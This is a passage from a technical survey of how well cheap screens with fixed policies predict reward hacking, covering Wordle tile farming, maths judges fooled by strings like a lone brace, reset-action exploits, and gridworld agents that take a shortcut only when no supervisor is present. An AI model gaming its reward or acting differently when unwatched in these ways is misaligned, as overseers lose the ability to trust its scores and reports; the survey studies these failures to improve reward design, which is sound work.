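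The penalised agent stopped covering dirt and delivered two units, but the penalty may not be the only cause. This agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from recordings of an honest policy. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote those recordings, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards the unpenalised agent's level.

The identity also implies that if the environment ended an episode after K gaming events, the number of deliveries could never be more than K below the proxy gain, whatever policy the agent had learned. The study did not test this in training.

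### A mismatch in the reported totals

Both agents finish with a proxy reading of 23 on the same layout, yet the study reports their total gains as 2 and 3. The grid has 25 cells. One is the bin and four start dirty, so the sensor's count starts at 20 and a final reading of 23 means a gain of 3.

This fits the penalised agent, which delivered two units and had a cost of 1. It covered nothing, so the cost must come from a unit it was still carrying at the end, although the study describes its policy as free of abandonment. The fourth unit was still on the floor.

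The reported gain of 2 for the other agent can't be right if its final reading was 23. Either the reading was 22, or the agent also picked up a third unit and kept it, in which case its gain and its cost were both 3. The second explanation would fit the study's claim that this agent discovered two ways of gaming the sensor. The agent delivered nothing in either case, so the main result stands, but the study's check of the identity is unreliable for this agent.

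### Four ways of scoring Wordle

A screen of a Wordle reward had a different outcome. In Wordle, a player has six turns to guess a hidden word. After each guess, a green tile marks a letter in the right place, a yellow tile a letter that belongs elsewhere in the word, and a grey tile a letter not in the word. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to get a small language model to game a reward for coloured tiles. The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters, and the game used 156 possible words. The true objective was a score that gave more credit for solving the word sooner.

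The experimenter first compared a random player with a competent solver on the same 150 words, under four weightings of the tiles. A weighting passed if the solver's average proxy score was at least 1.5 times the random player's and the proxy's correlation with the true score was at least 0.30.

| Proxy | What it rewards | Solver's score ÷ random player's | Correlation with true score | Words on which the solver scored higher | Verdict |
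|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiles | green worth twice a yellow | 2.41 | 0.75 | 95% | pass |
| equal_tiles | both worth the same | 1.91 | 0.72 | 93% | pass |
| yellow_heavy | yellow worth more than green | 1.72 | 0.67 | 95% | pass |
| yellow_only | yellow alone | 0.79 | −0.16 | 29% | fail |

The solver was a trained model, but it counts as a fixed policy here. It had learned first by imitating a rule-based player and then by reinforcement learning, mainly on solving the word, so its training had not used any of these proxies.

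These comparisons depend only on the ratio between the two tile weights, and the published results are enough to estimate the outcome for any other ratio. If the proxies are plain weighted sums, the solver outscores the random player whenever a green tile is worth more than about an eighth of a yellow one, and its score reaches 1.5 times the random player's when a green tile is worth about half a yellow one.

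The experimenter was looking for proxies that seemed credible but could be gamed, so a pass meant something different here than in an ordinary screen. Neither test policy tried to exploit the proxies. The results show that competent play earns more than random guessing, but not whether some other way of playing earns even more.

One way to game the reward is to farm tiles, choosing guesses that produce colour while avoiding the solution. The experimenter measured how much reward this could yield by using an oracle that knew the hidden word. When the reward was the average per turn, farming beat normal solving by only about 0.03 under the tiles reward and 0.04 under yellow_heavy. Using the total over the game instead made long games more valuable. Under yellow_heavy, a realistic farmer could then get 3.2 to 3.4, compared with 2.0 to 2.1 for a fast solver, a lead of about 1.2. A screen with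 a farming script would have flagged that reward. The experimenter's test used only averages, so it never checked the totals used as the reward in three of the later training runs.

### Seven runs without lasting gaming

The experimenter trained seven agents with GRPO, a method in which a model makes several attempts at the same problem and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The first four runs, H1 to H4, used the average reward per turn under the three proxies that had passed. H5 used the total reward under tiles, and H6 and H7 used the total under yellow_heavy. H7 also dropped the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

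None of the final agents met the test for gaming, which was a higher proxy score and a lower true score than the starting model. Some became better players. H3 solved 66.5% of its games and H4 solved 68.0%, compared with 57.5% for the starting model. H5's true score rose from about 0.269 to 0.308, even though its reward favoured long games.

H6 appeared to farm between groups 60 and 80 of its training games, when the average length rose to 5.38 turns and then 6.00, and the reward rose to 2.75. By group 100, the length was back to 3.75 turns and the reward to 1.73. However, the solver trained on groups of eight games with the same hidden word, and all three lengths are consistent with averages over eight games. If each figure comes from a single group, a hard word could have produced the long games without any change in strategy.

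The final test for gaming also used the average proxy per turn, so it could miss an agent that raised its total by playing longer. H6's average barely changed, from 0.407 to 0.405, and its true score fell from 0.297 to 0.287. H7's true score fell to 0.278 while its solve rate stayed at 60.5%. Differences this small could be noise.

The starting model probably did sample the behaviour that farming requires. In 200 of its games, length correlated with total reward at 0.47, and six-turn games earned about 2.00, compared with 1.06 for two-turn games.

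### Making the gaming policies by imitation

Since training had not produced a gaming policy, the experimenter wrote one as a script. The script uses only the coloured tiles a normal player would see and picks the guess with the highest expected yellow_heavy reward, minus a penalty for words that might be the solution. Its average proxy score was 0.568. A copy of the language model trained to imitate the script reached 0.521, while the copy's true score fell to 0.047 and its solve rate to 12.5%. The model was therefore able to represent the exploit, even though it had not learned it through reinforcement learning.

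The script's lead depends on which solver it is compared with. The solver from the original screen scores 0.396 on this proxy, 0.17 below the script. A better solver, trained longer to imitate the rule-based player, scores 0.516, which reduces the lead to about 0.05, close to the oracle's estimate. The starting model could therefore gain nearly as much average reward by playing better as by farming. That may explain the improvement in H3 and H4, but it doesn't explain H6 and H7, where farming yielded far more reward.

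The experimenter also wanted a policy that gamed the proxy while still solving games. A version that imitated four turns of farming followed by normal play at first seemed to work, with a true score 0.051 below the starting model's. But the same random generator chose both the hidden words and the moves, so policies that played games of different lengths had faced different words. When every policy faced the same words, two repeats gave differences in true score of −0.002 and +0.002, and the experimenter withdrew the result.

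Farming for about four and a half turns worked better. The resulting model solved 64.5% of its games, up from 53.0% for the starting model, and its proxy score rose from 0.390 to 0.527, but its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207. Counting only solved games would have made this look like an improvement. The result comes from one training seed, and the drop in true score is smaller than the one that disappeared on replication, though this comparison did use the same words for both models.

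The size of a script's lead predicted the outcome poorly in these two studies. In the cleaning grid, the covering script finished only 0.1 points ahead on a scale of 24, and the agent learned to game. In Wordle, a farmer could earn about 60% more than a fast solver, but the agents went back to solving. However, the cleaning agent started with random behaviour, while the Wordle agents started as competent players. The cleaning study also used only one layout and the Wordle study only one seed, so they provide little evidence about how often agents learn the gaming that a screen flags.

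### Fourteen fixed answers and seven judges

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested such predictions on many more training runs. The proxy reward is the verdict of a judge, a language model that decides whether an answer to a maths problem matches the correct one. Some judges accept answers with no mathematics in them, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues chose 14 such answers and submitted each to seven judges on 471 problems. The share of problems on which a judge accepts one of these answers is the average reward of a fixed policy that always gives it.

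The judges varied widely. xVerify accepted each string on at most 0.4% of the problems, while a judge built on Qwen3.6-35B accepted the opening brace on 84.7% and almost never accepted any other string.

High acceptance did not by itself lead to gaming. The 1.5-billion-parameter model to be trained almost never wrote these strings. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers belonged to any of the 14 types. In three runs against the most vulnerable judge, the model had not exploited any of them after 300 training steps. A designer who rejected that judge based only on the fixed answers would have predicted gaming that did not happen in these runs.

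To study which exploit wins when gaming does happen, Lyu and colleagues planted the strings. They first trained the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with each string replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them. They then predicted that the first string to take over would be the one with the highest exposure, meaning the number of times per training step that the model would write it and the judge would accept it:

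exposure = answers per step × how often the model writes the string × how often the judge accepts it

Each step used 256 answers. If the model writes one string 4% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the string's exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.6, or 6.1. A second string that the model writes only 0.3% of the time, but that the judge accepts 90% of the time, has an exposure of 0.7. Fixed-policy scores alone would rank the second string higher, even though its exposure is lower.

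Of the 33 runs with planted strings, 12 led to exploitation. The string with the highest acceptance rate was the first to take over in six of those runs, and the string with the highest exposure was first in all 12. A random pick from the 14 strings would rarely be right, so the fixed scores had some predictive value. They predicted much better when combined with a sample of the starting policy's behaviour.

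Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten further runs. In six, they planted only two strings, chosen so that exposure gave a different prediction from either acceptance or frequency alone. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six. In the other four runs, they blocked one string by rule, and exposure predicted the winning string in three, while acceptance predicted it in none. Acceptance mattered more later in training. By the end of three of the six two-string runs, the string that the judge accepted more often had replaced the first one.

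Gaming occurred in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. The same judge and planted strings could therefore give different results depending on the training problems, and a score for a fixed answer doesn't capture this effect.

A pass was the most reliable screening verdict in the study. xVerify passed, and none of the 14 types exploited it in any of its six training runs. General accuracy was a less reliable guide. Of two related judges, the one that graded ordinary answers more accurately was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the other was exploited in only one.

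It is unclear how well exposure would predict gaming if nobody had planted the exploits. In most of these runs, planted strings made up about a quarter of the preliminary training data, and the study used one small model. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that the initial rate of gaming alone did not determine when gaming became dominant in models learning to write code. The timing also varied with the training recipe and even between repeated runs. This doesn't rule out predicting which exploit comes first, but it makes any prediction of when or whether one will appear much less certain.

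### Searching hundreds of rewards

The studies above compared at most a few rewards in each environment. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) searched a larger space of rewards, using random search and a linear program built on the feature totals of a fixed target policy. The program looks for a reward under which the target policy's action beats every alternative in every state by some margin. The study then measured how often learning agents took the correct action over 100,000 steps. It aimed to speed up learning in small gridworlds and included no exploiting policies.

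In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for a reward that would help agents explore gridworlds with keys and doors. Each candidate gives the agent four needs, which it satisfies by seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, or operating a door or box. Each need has a level h between 0 and 1 and a weight w. The agent earns a reward whenever the total drive, the sum of w × h², falls. The search covers 12 numbers: the weights and the rates at which needs fall and grow back.

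Metoyer evaluated all 240 candidates by training agents. The search used six agents for each candidate and 120 more to re-test the finalists, for a total of 1,560 runs of about two million steps each, or 3.1 billion steps. The results were still noisy. One of the two search methods used earlier results to choose new candidates, and all three of its finalists scored 0.10 to 0.18 lower with fresh seeds, on a scale from 0 to 1.

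A later test of the winning reward resembled a screen. Metoyer added an action that resets every need to zero without penalty. All needs start at 0.5, so an agent that resets in its first step earns 0.25 times the sum of the weights, which was 0.64. Because this number was positive, Metoyer predicted in a public record that learning would collapse. The average success rate over training was 0.829 for 20 agents without the reset action and 0.136 for 20 agents with it.

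Comparing total returns could have given the opposite prediction. The needs can't fall below zero, and every weight in the winning reward is positive, so no policy can earn more than 0.64 from them in an episode. Ignoring discounting, a script that pressed reset and then finished the task would earn nearly that much plus the task reward. It would outscore a script that only pressed reset, so a strict-reversal rule would pass the reward. Metoyer's earlier work found the same kind of failure with a hand-designed reward, where agents kept pressing reset and stopped solving the task although solving it was optimal. Metoyer's rule of flagging any positive return from the reset was right in the new test, but it would also reject many rewards on which agents might learn well.

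*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* used little compute to screen candidate rewards before training agents on them. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten weighted-sum rewards. The system ranked them by how well they agreed with earlier preferences between pairs of recorded drives, and trained agents on the best five. The agreement score is the number of matching pairs minus mismatches, divided by the total, so a reward that matches 70 pairs out of 100 scores 0.4. The recorded drives came from agents trained in earlier rounds, but the recordings were fixed by the time the system scored a new reward.

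The researchers tested whether a reward with a higher agreement score also produced the preferred agent after training. The score's predictions were well above chance only once about 100 preferences were available. Each search collected ten preferences per round, so the check had at most 30 by the last round, and the researchers concluded that it had probably contributed little. More than 100 may be needed, because the preferences used to score the rewards were a subset of those used to test the predictions.

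*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* decides whether to train on a revised reward by comparing the average reward per step of successful and failed trajectories, which allows for differences in length. Its agents matched or beat agents trained on expert-written rewards on 10 of 12 simulated robot-arm tasks. Neither system trained agents on the rewards its check rejected, so we can't tell from their results how many good rewards were rejected. Training on a random sample of the rejected rewards would have provided an estimate.

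## Why learned agents depart from the fixed policies

A screen compares the rewards that a few fixed policies receive. Training starts from one policy and changes it gradually, so what the agent learns also depends on what it can do, what it tries early on and how strongly each reward changes its behaviour. An agent may therefore game a reward function that passed the screen, or behave well on one that the screen flagged.

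### Larger agents and the merging car

Pan and colleagues trained agents of different sizes, each on one of nine faulty proxies, in four simulated environments: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Depending on the environment, the largest agents had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. The researchers measured each agent's true reward separately.

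For five of the nine proxies, larger agents earned less true reward. In four of those, the drop was sudden because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour at a certain size. Only one of the four misweighted proxies led to gaming, but three of the four that measured the wrong quantity did, and so did the only one whose scope was too narrow. Nine proxies are too few to support a general rule, but most of the gaming came from faults that a search over weights can't fix.

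The traffic case shows that a flagged exploit may appear only in larger agents. With average speed as the proxy, large agents stopped the merging car on the ramp, while small agents merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Suppose 15 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all 16 average 20 metres per second. If it stays put, the other 15 drive at 22 and the average is 15 × 22 / 16 = 20.6. A script that parks on the ramp would therefore expose the fault in the proxy. A designer who trained only a small agent would wrongly dismiss this flag as a false alarm, because a larger agent would also park on the ramp.

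Some exploits would be harder to script. In the pandemic simulator, the proxy left out political cost. Larger agents imposed restrictions earlier than small ones did. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but it was politically costly because the public could see few signs of infection at that point. A designer would have to work out the right timing before writing this policy by hand.

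The agent's degree of control and its training time mattered as well as its size. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In Riverraid, where the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Larger agents had not gamed that proxy, so the count of five would probably have been higher if the researchers had varied training time for every proxy.

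Greater capability can also make a flagged reward turn out well. Another Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving and penalised it for shooting, while the true objective was the game score. A script that dodges everything might well earn more proxy reward and fewer points than one that shoots well and crashes early. But larger agents flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose together. (Some agents found a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level, where it survives without shooting or scoring. No designer would script that without knowing about the bug.)

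Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of an agent, once when it was less than 1% of the way through training and once at its highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower in the trained agent, though usually still positive. A correlation measured on simple behaviour may overstate how well the proxy will track the true objective once an agent has been trained.

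Later studies of language models disagree about how model size affects gaming. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that gaming appeared only above a certain size, and that its rate rose from 0.48 at 7 billion parameters to 0.65 at 14 billion. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models gamed less, although its 32-billion-parameter model still gamed at a rate of 11.9% under the better reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited a weak grader to a similar extent, but a panel of reference graders scored the larger ones higher.

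*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, does not infer a general effect of scale from such comparisons, because the models also differ in training, prompting and architecture. That seems right, since a larger model can be better at both the task and the exploit, and which it learns depends on the reward and the training.

### Language models trained in safety gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on text versions of the safety gridworlds. They trained the models with GRPO on the observed reward and used the hidden reward only for evaluation.

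Two of the tasks had a hidden reward that differed from the observed one. In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut across a tile. It loses observed reward for this only when a supervisor is present, but it loses hidden reward either way. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps, but it earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The table gives approximate results for the two largest models after training.

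| Task | Parameters | Observed reward, before → after | Hidden reward, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7 billion | −50 → 25 | −56 → 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14 billion | −63 → 40 | −63 → 25 |
| Boat Race | 7 billion | −24 → 22 | −23 → 0 |
| Boat Race | 14 billion | −35 → 22 | −29 → 0 |

(In the first row, the results after training are for two of three runs, as the third stalled. The 14-billion runs stopped before they had fully converged.)

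Training created a clear gap between the two rewards. By these figures, the hidden reward also rose in every row, because the untrained models could barely do the tasks. Çağatan and Zhao nevertheless conclude that training fails to improve it. The Absent Supervisor gap is 15 points at both sizes in the rounded figures, though Çağatan and Zhao write that it narrows at 14 billion parameters.

A screen would probably have flagged Absent Supervisor, since the shortcut earns more observed reward whenever the supervisor is away. Boat Race is less clear. The trained models moved back and forth over one arrow tile and earned about 22 in observed reward. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the task and averaged 24.1 on the observed reward and 48.4 on the hidden one. A screen comparing these two policies would therefore score the intended one, completing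 laps, slightly higher. A rule that flags a reward only when the gaming policy scores higher would pass this one, but a rule that also flags near-ties might not.

The trained models never sampled a full lap, so GRPO had no laps to reinforce. Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies:

- Giving credit for individual steps instead of whole episodes made no difference.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but didn't prevent it.
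- Letting the model see its last ten steps instead of two also failed.
- A small bonus for randomness had no effect on the gaming, and a bonus ten times larger made the outputs incoherent.

In a third task, Island Navigation, the observed reward is the true objective, so no ranking reversal is possible. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. It loses a point for each step, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal or enters the water. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, because ending the episode after a few steps loses fewer points than wandering for 50. Reaching the goal would have earned about 45 points, but the model learned to do this in only one of the 14-billion-parameter runs.

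### A reset action that stops learning

Agents can also learn an easily reached exploit instead of the task when the exploit earns much less. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) built a reward that allows this and gave agents a reset action that exploits it. The main task was a small gridworld in which the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. Solving it earns up to 1 point.

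The agent also earns reward for reducing a drive, as in the searched reward described earlier. Here it has three equally weighted needs (seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors), so the drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The agent loses reward when the drive rises, so over an episode, ignoring discounting, these rewards add up to

drive at the start − drive at the end

which can't exceed 0.75. Discounting doesn't raise that limit. Pressing reset in the first step brings the drive to zero and earns the full 0.75 at once.

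An agent that never solves the task therefore earns at most 0.75, however often it presses reset. Metoyer calculated that, with needs that grow by 1/160 per step, the shortest solution earned at least 1.419 on each of 200 layouts, even without a reset. A screen that compared a solving script with one that only pressed reset would pass this reward by a wide margin.

The trained agents did not learn to solve the task. With the reset action available, 2 of 80 succeeded, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second gridworld the figures were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20. (The calculation has a gap, which Metoyer acknowledges. It assumes full knowledge of each layout, while the agents saw only a 7×7 area around them.)

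With a penalty of 0.1 points for each press of reset, agents again solved the task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01, only 3 of 20 did. A rough calculation suggests why. An agent that chooses at random among its seven actions presses reset about 91 times in a 640-step episode. At 0.1 per press it loses 9.1 points, far more than the 0.75 it can gain. At 0.01 it loses 0.9, which is close to what it can gain.

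In Metoyer's later experiment with the searched reward, all 20 agents without the reset action solved the task, compared with 4 of the 20 with it. This drop was more than the loss of the reward's benefit, because agents trained on the task reward alone averaged 0.286 success over training, compared with 0.136 for agents with the searched reward and the reset action, although the two groups used different seeds.

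In the last tenth of training, these agents pressed reset on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from random choice. Their behaviour remained close to random overall, yet they collected 0.637 of the possible 0.640 points from their needs. So they had mostly failed to learn anything else, and had not settled on an efficient exploit.

A likely reason is that the reset used up the rewards that would have guided the agents. In this reward, the needs for picking up, dropping and opening things never increase again, so after one press of reset those events earn nothing for the rest of the episode. A random agent has a 95% chance of pressing reset within 20 steps, and the shortest solutions on the layouts in Metoyer's earlier study took 9 to 26 steps. This doesn't explain why the agents did worse than with the task reward alone.

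The search never used an environment with a reset action, and Metoyer concludes that a selection environment "can only select against failures it contains". Likewise, a list of scripts can only reveal the failures that those scripts produce.

### How a middling reward stalls training

Many methods for training language models, including GRPO, are policy-gradient methods. They make outputs more likely if they earn more than the policy's current average, and less likely if they earn less. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simple version, where the policy gives each output a score and chooses it with probability proportional to e^score. If the outputs have no features in common, the score of output y changes at the rate

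π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is its current probability, r(y) is its proxy reward and V is the policy's average proxy reward. The effect of a reward therefore depends on how often the policy already produces the output.

Suppose a model can answer a question correctly, take a shortcut or write nonsense.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy reward | Rate of change of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
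| Correct answer | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 0.018 |
| Shortcut | 0.60 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.408 |
| Nonsense | 0.38 | −1 | −1 | −0.426 |

The average proxy reward is 0.02 + 0.48 − 0.38 = 0.12. The proxy overrates the shortcut, but it scores the correct answer highest and ranks no pair of outputs in the wrong order, so a screen with one script for each output would pass it. It does rank some mixtures of the three outputs in the wrong order, as almost any proxy does.

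But the shortcut's score rises 23 times as fast as the correct answer's. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, the correct answer becomes less likely even as its score rises. If training continues under the formula, the correct answer's probability drops to about 0.14% before recovering, and takes nearly 4,000 units of training time to reach 50%. If the proxy instead gives the shortcut its true reward of −1, the correct answer reaches 50% in about 19 units.

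The agent would eventually learn the correct answer in either case, but a real training run might end long before then. Shang and colleagues prove that the less likely the best output is at the start, the longer the policy can stay stuck on the middling one, with no upper limit on the delay. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients, and outputs that share no features. When outputs do share features, their similarity can lengthen or shorten the delay.

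They also tested the idea on a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, with instructions that set two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When the model started out much better at one constraint, the half-point reward could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the stricter reward could lead it to learn both. When it started out about equally good at each, both rewards usually worked. There were exceptions, including cases where the model learned both constraints with the half-point reward but failed to with the stricter one.

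### Reward errors that do no harm

The same formula explains why some reward errors hardly matter. An output loses probability if its proxy reward is below the policy's average, and how far below makes little difference. So if the proxy ranks two useless behaviours in the wrong order but scores both below average, training will usually avoid both.

An error in the reward also has little effect if the policy almost never produces the output that is scored wrongly. This fits the case of the judge that accepted a lone opening brace on most problems. A model that hardly ever wrote a lone brace failed to exploit that judge in 300 training steps. Shang and colleagues prove a limit on the effect of such errors, but the output has to be far rarer for the limit to hold over longer training. For an error of 2 points and features of length 1, the policy is guaranteed to shift by at most 1% over one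 unit of training time only if the output's starting probability is below about 1 in 2 million. For the same guarantee over two units, the probability has to be below about 1 in 50 billion.

An error in the proxy can even help. Suppose the shortcut is really worth 0.8 and the proxy wrongly gives it −1. A policy trained on the proxy then reaches the correct answer in 19 units instead of getting stuck on the shortcut. At that point it still averages only 0.48, while a policy trained on the true reward averages 0.77 because it has nearly settled on the shortcut. The policy trained on the proxy catches up about two units later and then approaches 1.

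Results from Shang and colleagues weaken the case for judging a reward by how many pairs it ranks correctly. They trained each of four language models on 13 reward models, with a separate reward model standing in for the true objective. They compared ordinary ranking accuracy with a version that ignores a mistake if the overrated outputs still score below the language model's average. The adjusted version usually predicted the improvement in true reward better, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4.

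A designer can easily adopt this adjustment by running the untrained agent for a few episodes and recording its average proxy reward. A reversal is less worrying if the overrated script scores below that average than if it scores above it. The adjustment probably works better for single outputs than for long episodes, where an agent might learn part of a low-scoring behaviour as a step towards another behaviour.

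### Where training starts and how far it can move

Since the formula depends on the current policy, agents that start from different policies can learn different behaviour from the same reward. The Wordle agents started as competent players and did not settle on farming tiles. But Çağatan and Zhao attribute the gaming in their gridworlds to competence, because the models could read the grid well enough to head for the nearest reward and never explored further. Their evidence is mixed, since the untrained models scored close to the minimum on every task. The outcome probably depends on whether the starting policy is closer to the task or to the exploit.

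Even within one study, the policy that training starts from can vary between environments. Liu and colleagues started from pre-trained policies in their traffic, glucose and pandemic simulators, and from a random one in the tomato-watering gridworld. A screen that uses only scripted policies would produce the same result for a proxy whichever way training started.

Designers can also discourage an agent from moving far from its starting policy or another trusted policy. Training then maximises

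proxy return − λ × distance from the trusted policy

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an exploit earns 6 points more than the trusted policy and lies at a distance of 16. With λ = 0.5, the exploit's adjusted score is 6 − 8 = −2, so it loses to the trusted policy, whose distance is zero. A designer who plans to use such a penalty can subtract it from each script's score before comparing them, and some of the flags will disappear.

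The protection depends on how the designer measures distance between policies. Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalizing changes in the agent's actions with penalizing changes in the states and actions it visits, and found that the second generally worked better. (The two penalties are equivalent for a language model that gives a single response to each prompt.) In the insulin simulator, policies with very similar actions produced very different glucose levels. The agent chooses a dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day, so an extra 0.05 units each time adds up to 14.4 units a day.

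A weak penalty for moving away from the starting model may not prevent gaming. Çağatan and Zhao used one with a coefficient of 0.01 during training, and their models still gamed both tasks.

### The direction of each error

The table shows whether each cause leads a screen to a false pass or a false flag. In a false pass, the screen accepts a reward, but the agent trained on it games the proxy or fails to learn the task. In a false flag, the screen rejects a reward on which the agent would have behaved well.

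| Cause | Screen's error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds an exploit that nobody scripted | False pass | Early restrictions in the pandemic simulator |
| The agent can't carry out a scripted exploit, or doesn't find it | False flag | Small agents that merge onto the highway |
| The agent does the task better than the intended script | False flag | Larger agents in Riverraid |
| The agent reaches an exploit early, although the task earns more | False pass | The reset action |
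| A likely but bad output earns a middling reward | False pass | The shortcut in the three-output example |
| The overrated behaviour scores below the agent's average or almost never occurs | False flag | The judge that accepts an opening brace |
| Training starts close to the intended behaviour | False flag | The Wordle agents |
| Training starts close to an exploit | False pass | Moving back and forth in Boat Race |
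| A penalty keeps the agent near a trusted policy | False flag, if the screen ignores the penalty | The exploit with an adjusted score of −2 |

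## Other ways to test a reward function, from direct comparison to full training

A screen is one of several tests a designer can run on a candidate reward. Some compare the candidate with a reference reward without training an agent. Others train agents, either briefly or until they stop improving. The table lists the tests roughly in order of how much compute they need.

| Test | What goes in | What comes out | What it establishes |
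|---|---|---|---|
| Reward distance | A reference reward and a sample of transitions | A number that is 0 for equivalent rewards | A limit on the true return lost by optimising the proxy, if the sample covers the right transitions |
| Screen with fixed policies | Scripts, a simulator and a ranking of the scripts | A flag or a pass | Whether the proxy reverses a pair of scripts |
| Ranking of generated policies | Better and worse recorded trajectories, and a simulator | A rank correlation | Whether the proxy rises as behaviour gets closer to an expert's |
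| Partial training | Several candidates, a measurable task reward and a training budget | Partly trained agents | Which candidates look best so far |
| Full training | One candidate and a full training run | A trained agent | How that agent behaves in that environment |

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to compare a candidate directly with the true reward. The EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) ignores scaling and potential-based shaping, since neither changes which policy is best. Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Calculating the EPIC distance takes three steps.

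1. Remove the shaping. Replace the reward for each transition with

   R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

   where S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn at random. Shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s), so subtracting the average reward for leaving s cancels it. The average for leaving s′ cancels γΦ(s′) in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.
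2. Draw a sample of transitions and calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards.
3. Convert the correlation to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Perfectly correlated rewards are at distance 0, unrelated ones at 0.71 and opposite ones at 1.

Suppose a robot moves between a hall and a workshop, with γ = 0.5, and the true reward is 1 for every step that ends in the workshop. One candidate adds shaping to the true reward, with a potential of 4 in the workshop and 0 in the hall. Another gives 1 for entering the workshop and nothing for staying there, so an agent maximizing it would keep walking in and out.

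| Move | True | Shaped | Entry bonus | True, adjusted | Shaped, adjusted | Entry bonus, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| Hall to workshop | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Workshop to hall | 0 | −4 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| Workshop to workshop | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

Without the adjustment in the first step, the two candidates would be about equally far from the true reward, at distances of 0.45 and 0.46. With it, the shaped reward has a distance of 0 and the entry bonus 0.53.

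Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the harm a proxy can do. If an agent follows the best policy under the proxy instead of the best one under the true reward, it loses at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

in true return. Here ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward. K has to be large enough that neither policy makes any transition, at any time step, more than K times as often as the sample contains it.

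The limit is loose. If ‖R‖ is about equal to the largest single reward, no policy can lose more than 2‖R‖/(1 − γ), so the limit is informative only when the distance is below 1/(8K). That requires a correlation above 0.97 with K = 1, and above 0.9997 with K = 10. The result is probably more useful as proof that the loss shrinks to zero with the distance than as a numerical limit. A large distance also doesn't guarantee a loss; for example, if the environment moves the agent at random regardless of its actions, every policy gets the same return.

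### A fault that the sample misses

Gleave and colleagues sampled the transitions from fixed policies. In a maze where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal, they used a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture of the two. They then trained agents on several rewards and measured the agents' true returns (closer to zero is better).

| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Trained agent's return |
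|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, the distance predicted which ones would train good agents, even in a second maze with the wall moved. Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward, Mirage, to defeat the method. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it gives more reward than at the goal. The random policy rarely reached that spot, and the expert had no reason to go there. With samples from either policy, Mirage looked closer to the true reward than any learned reward did, but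 the agent trained on it was one of the worst.

The mixture exposed the fault because it often got around the wall and then strayed from the goal. A designer can do the same in a screen by adding a version of the intended script that sometimes takes random actions. A few visits to the mirage are enough for the distance, because each transition counts separately, but a screen needs a policy that goes there and stays long enough to outscore the intended script.

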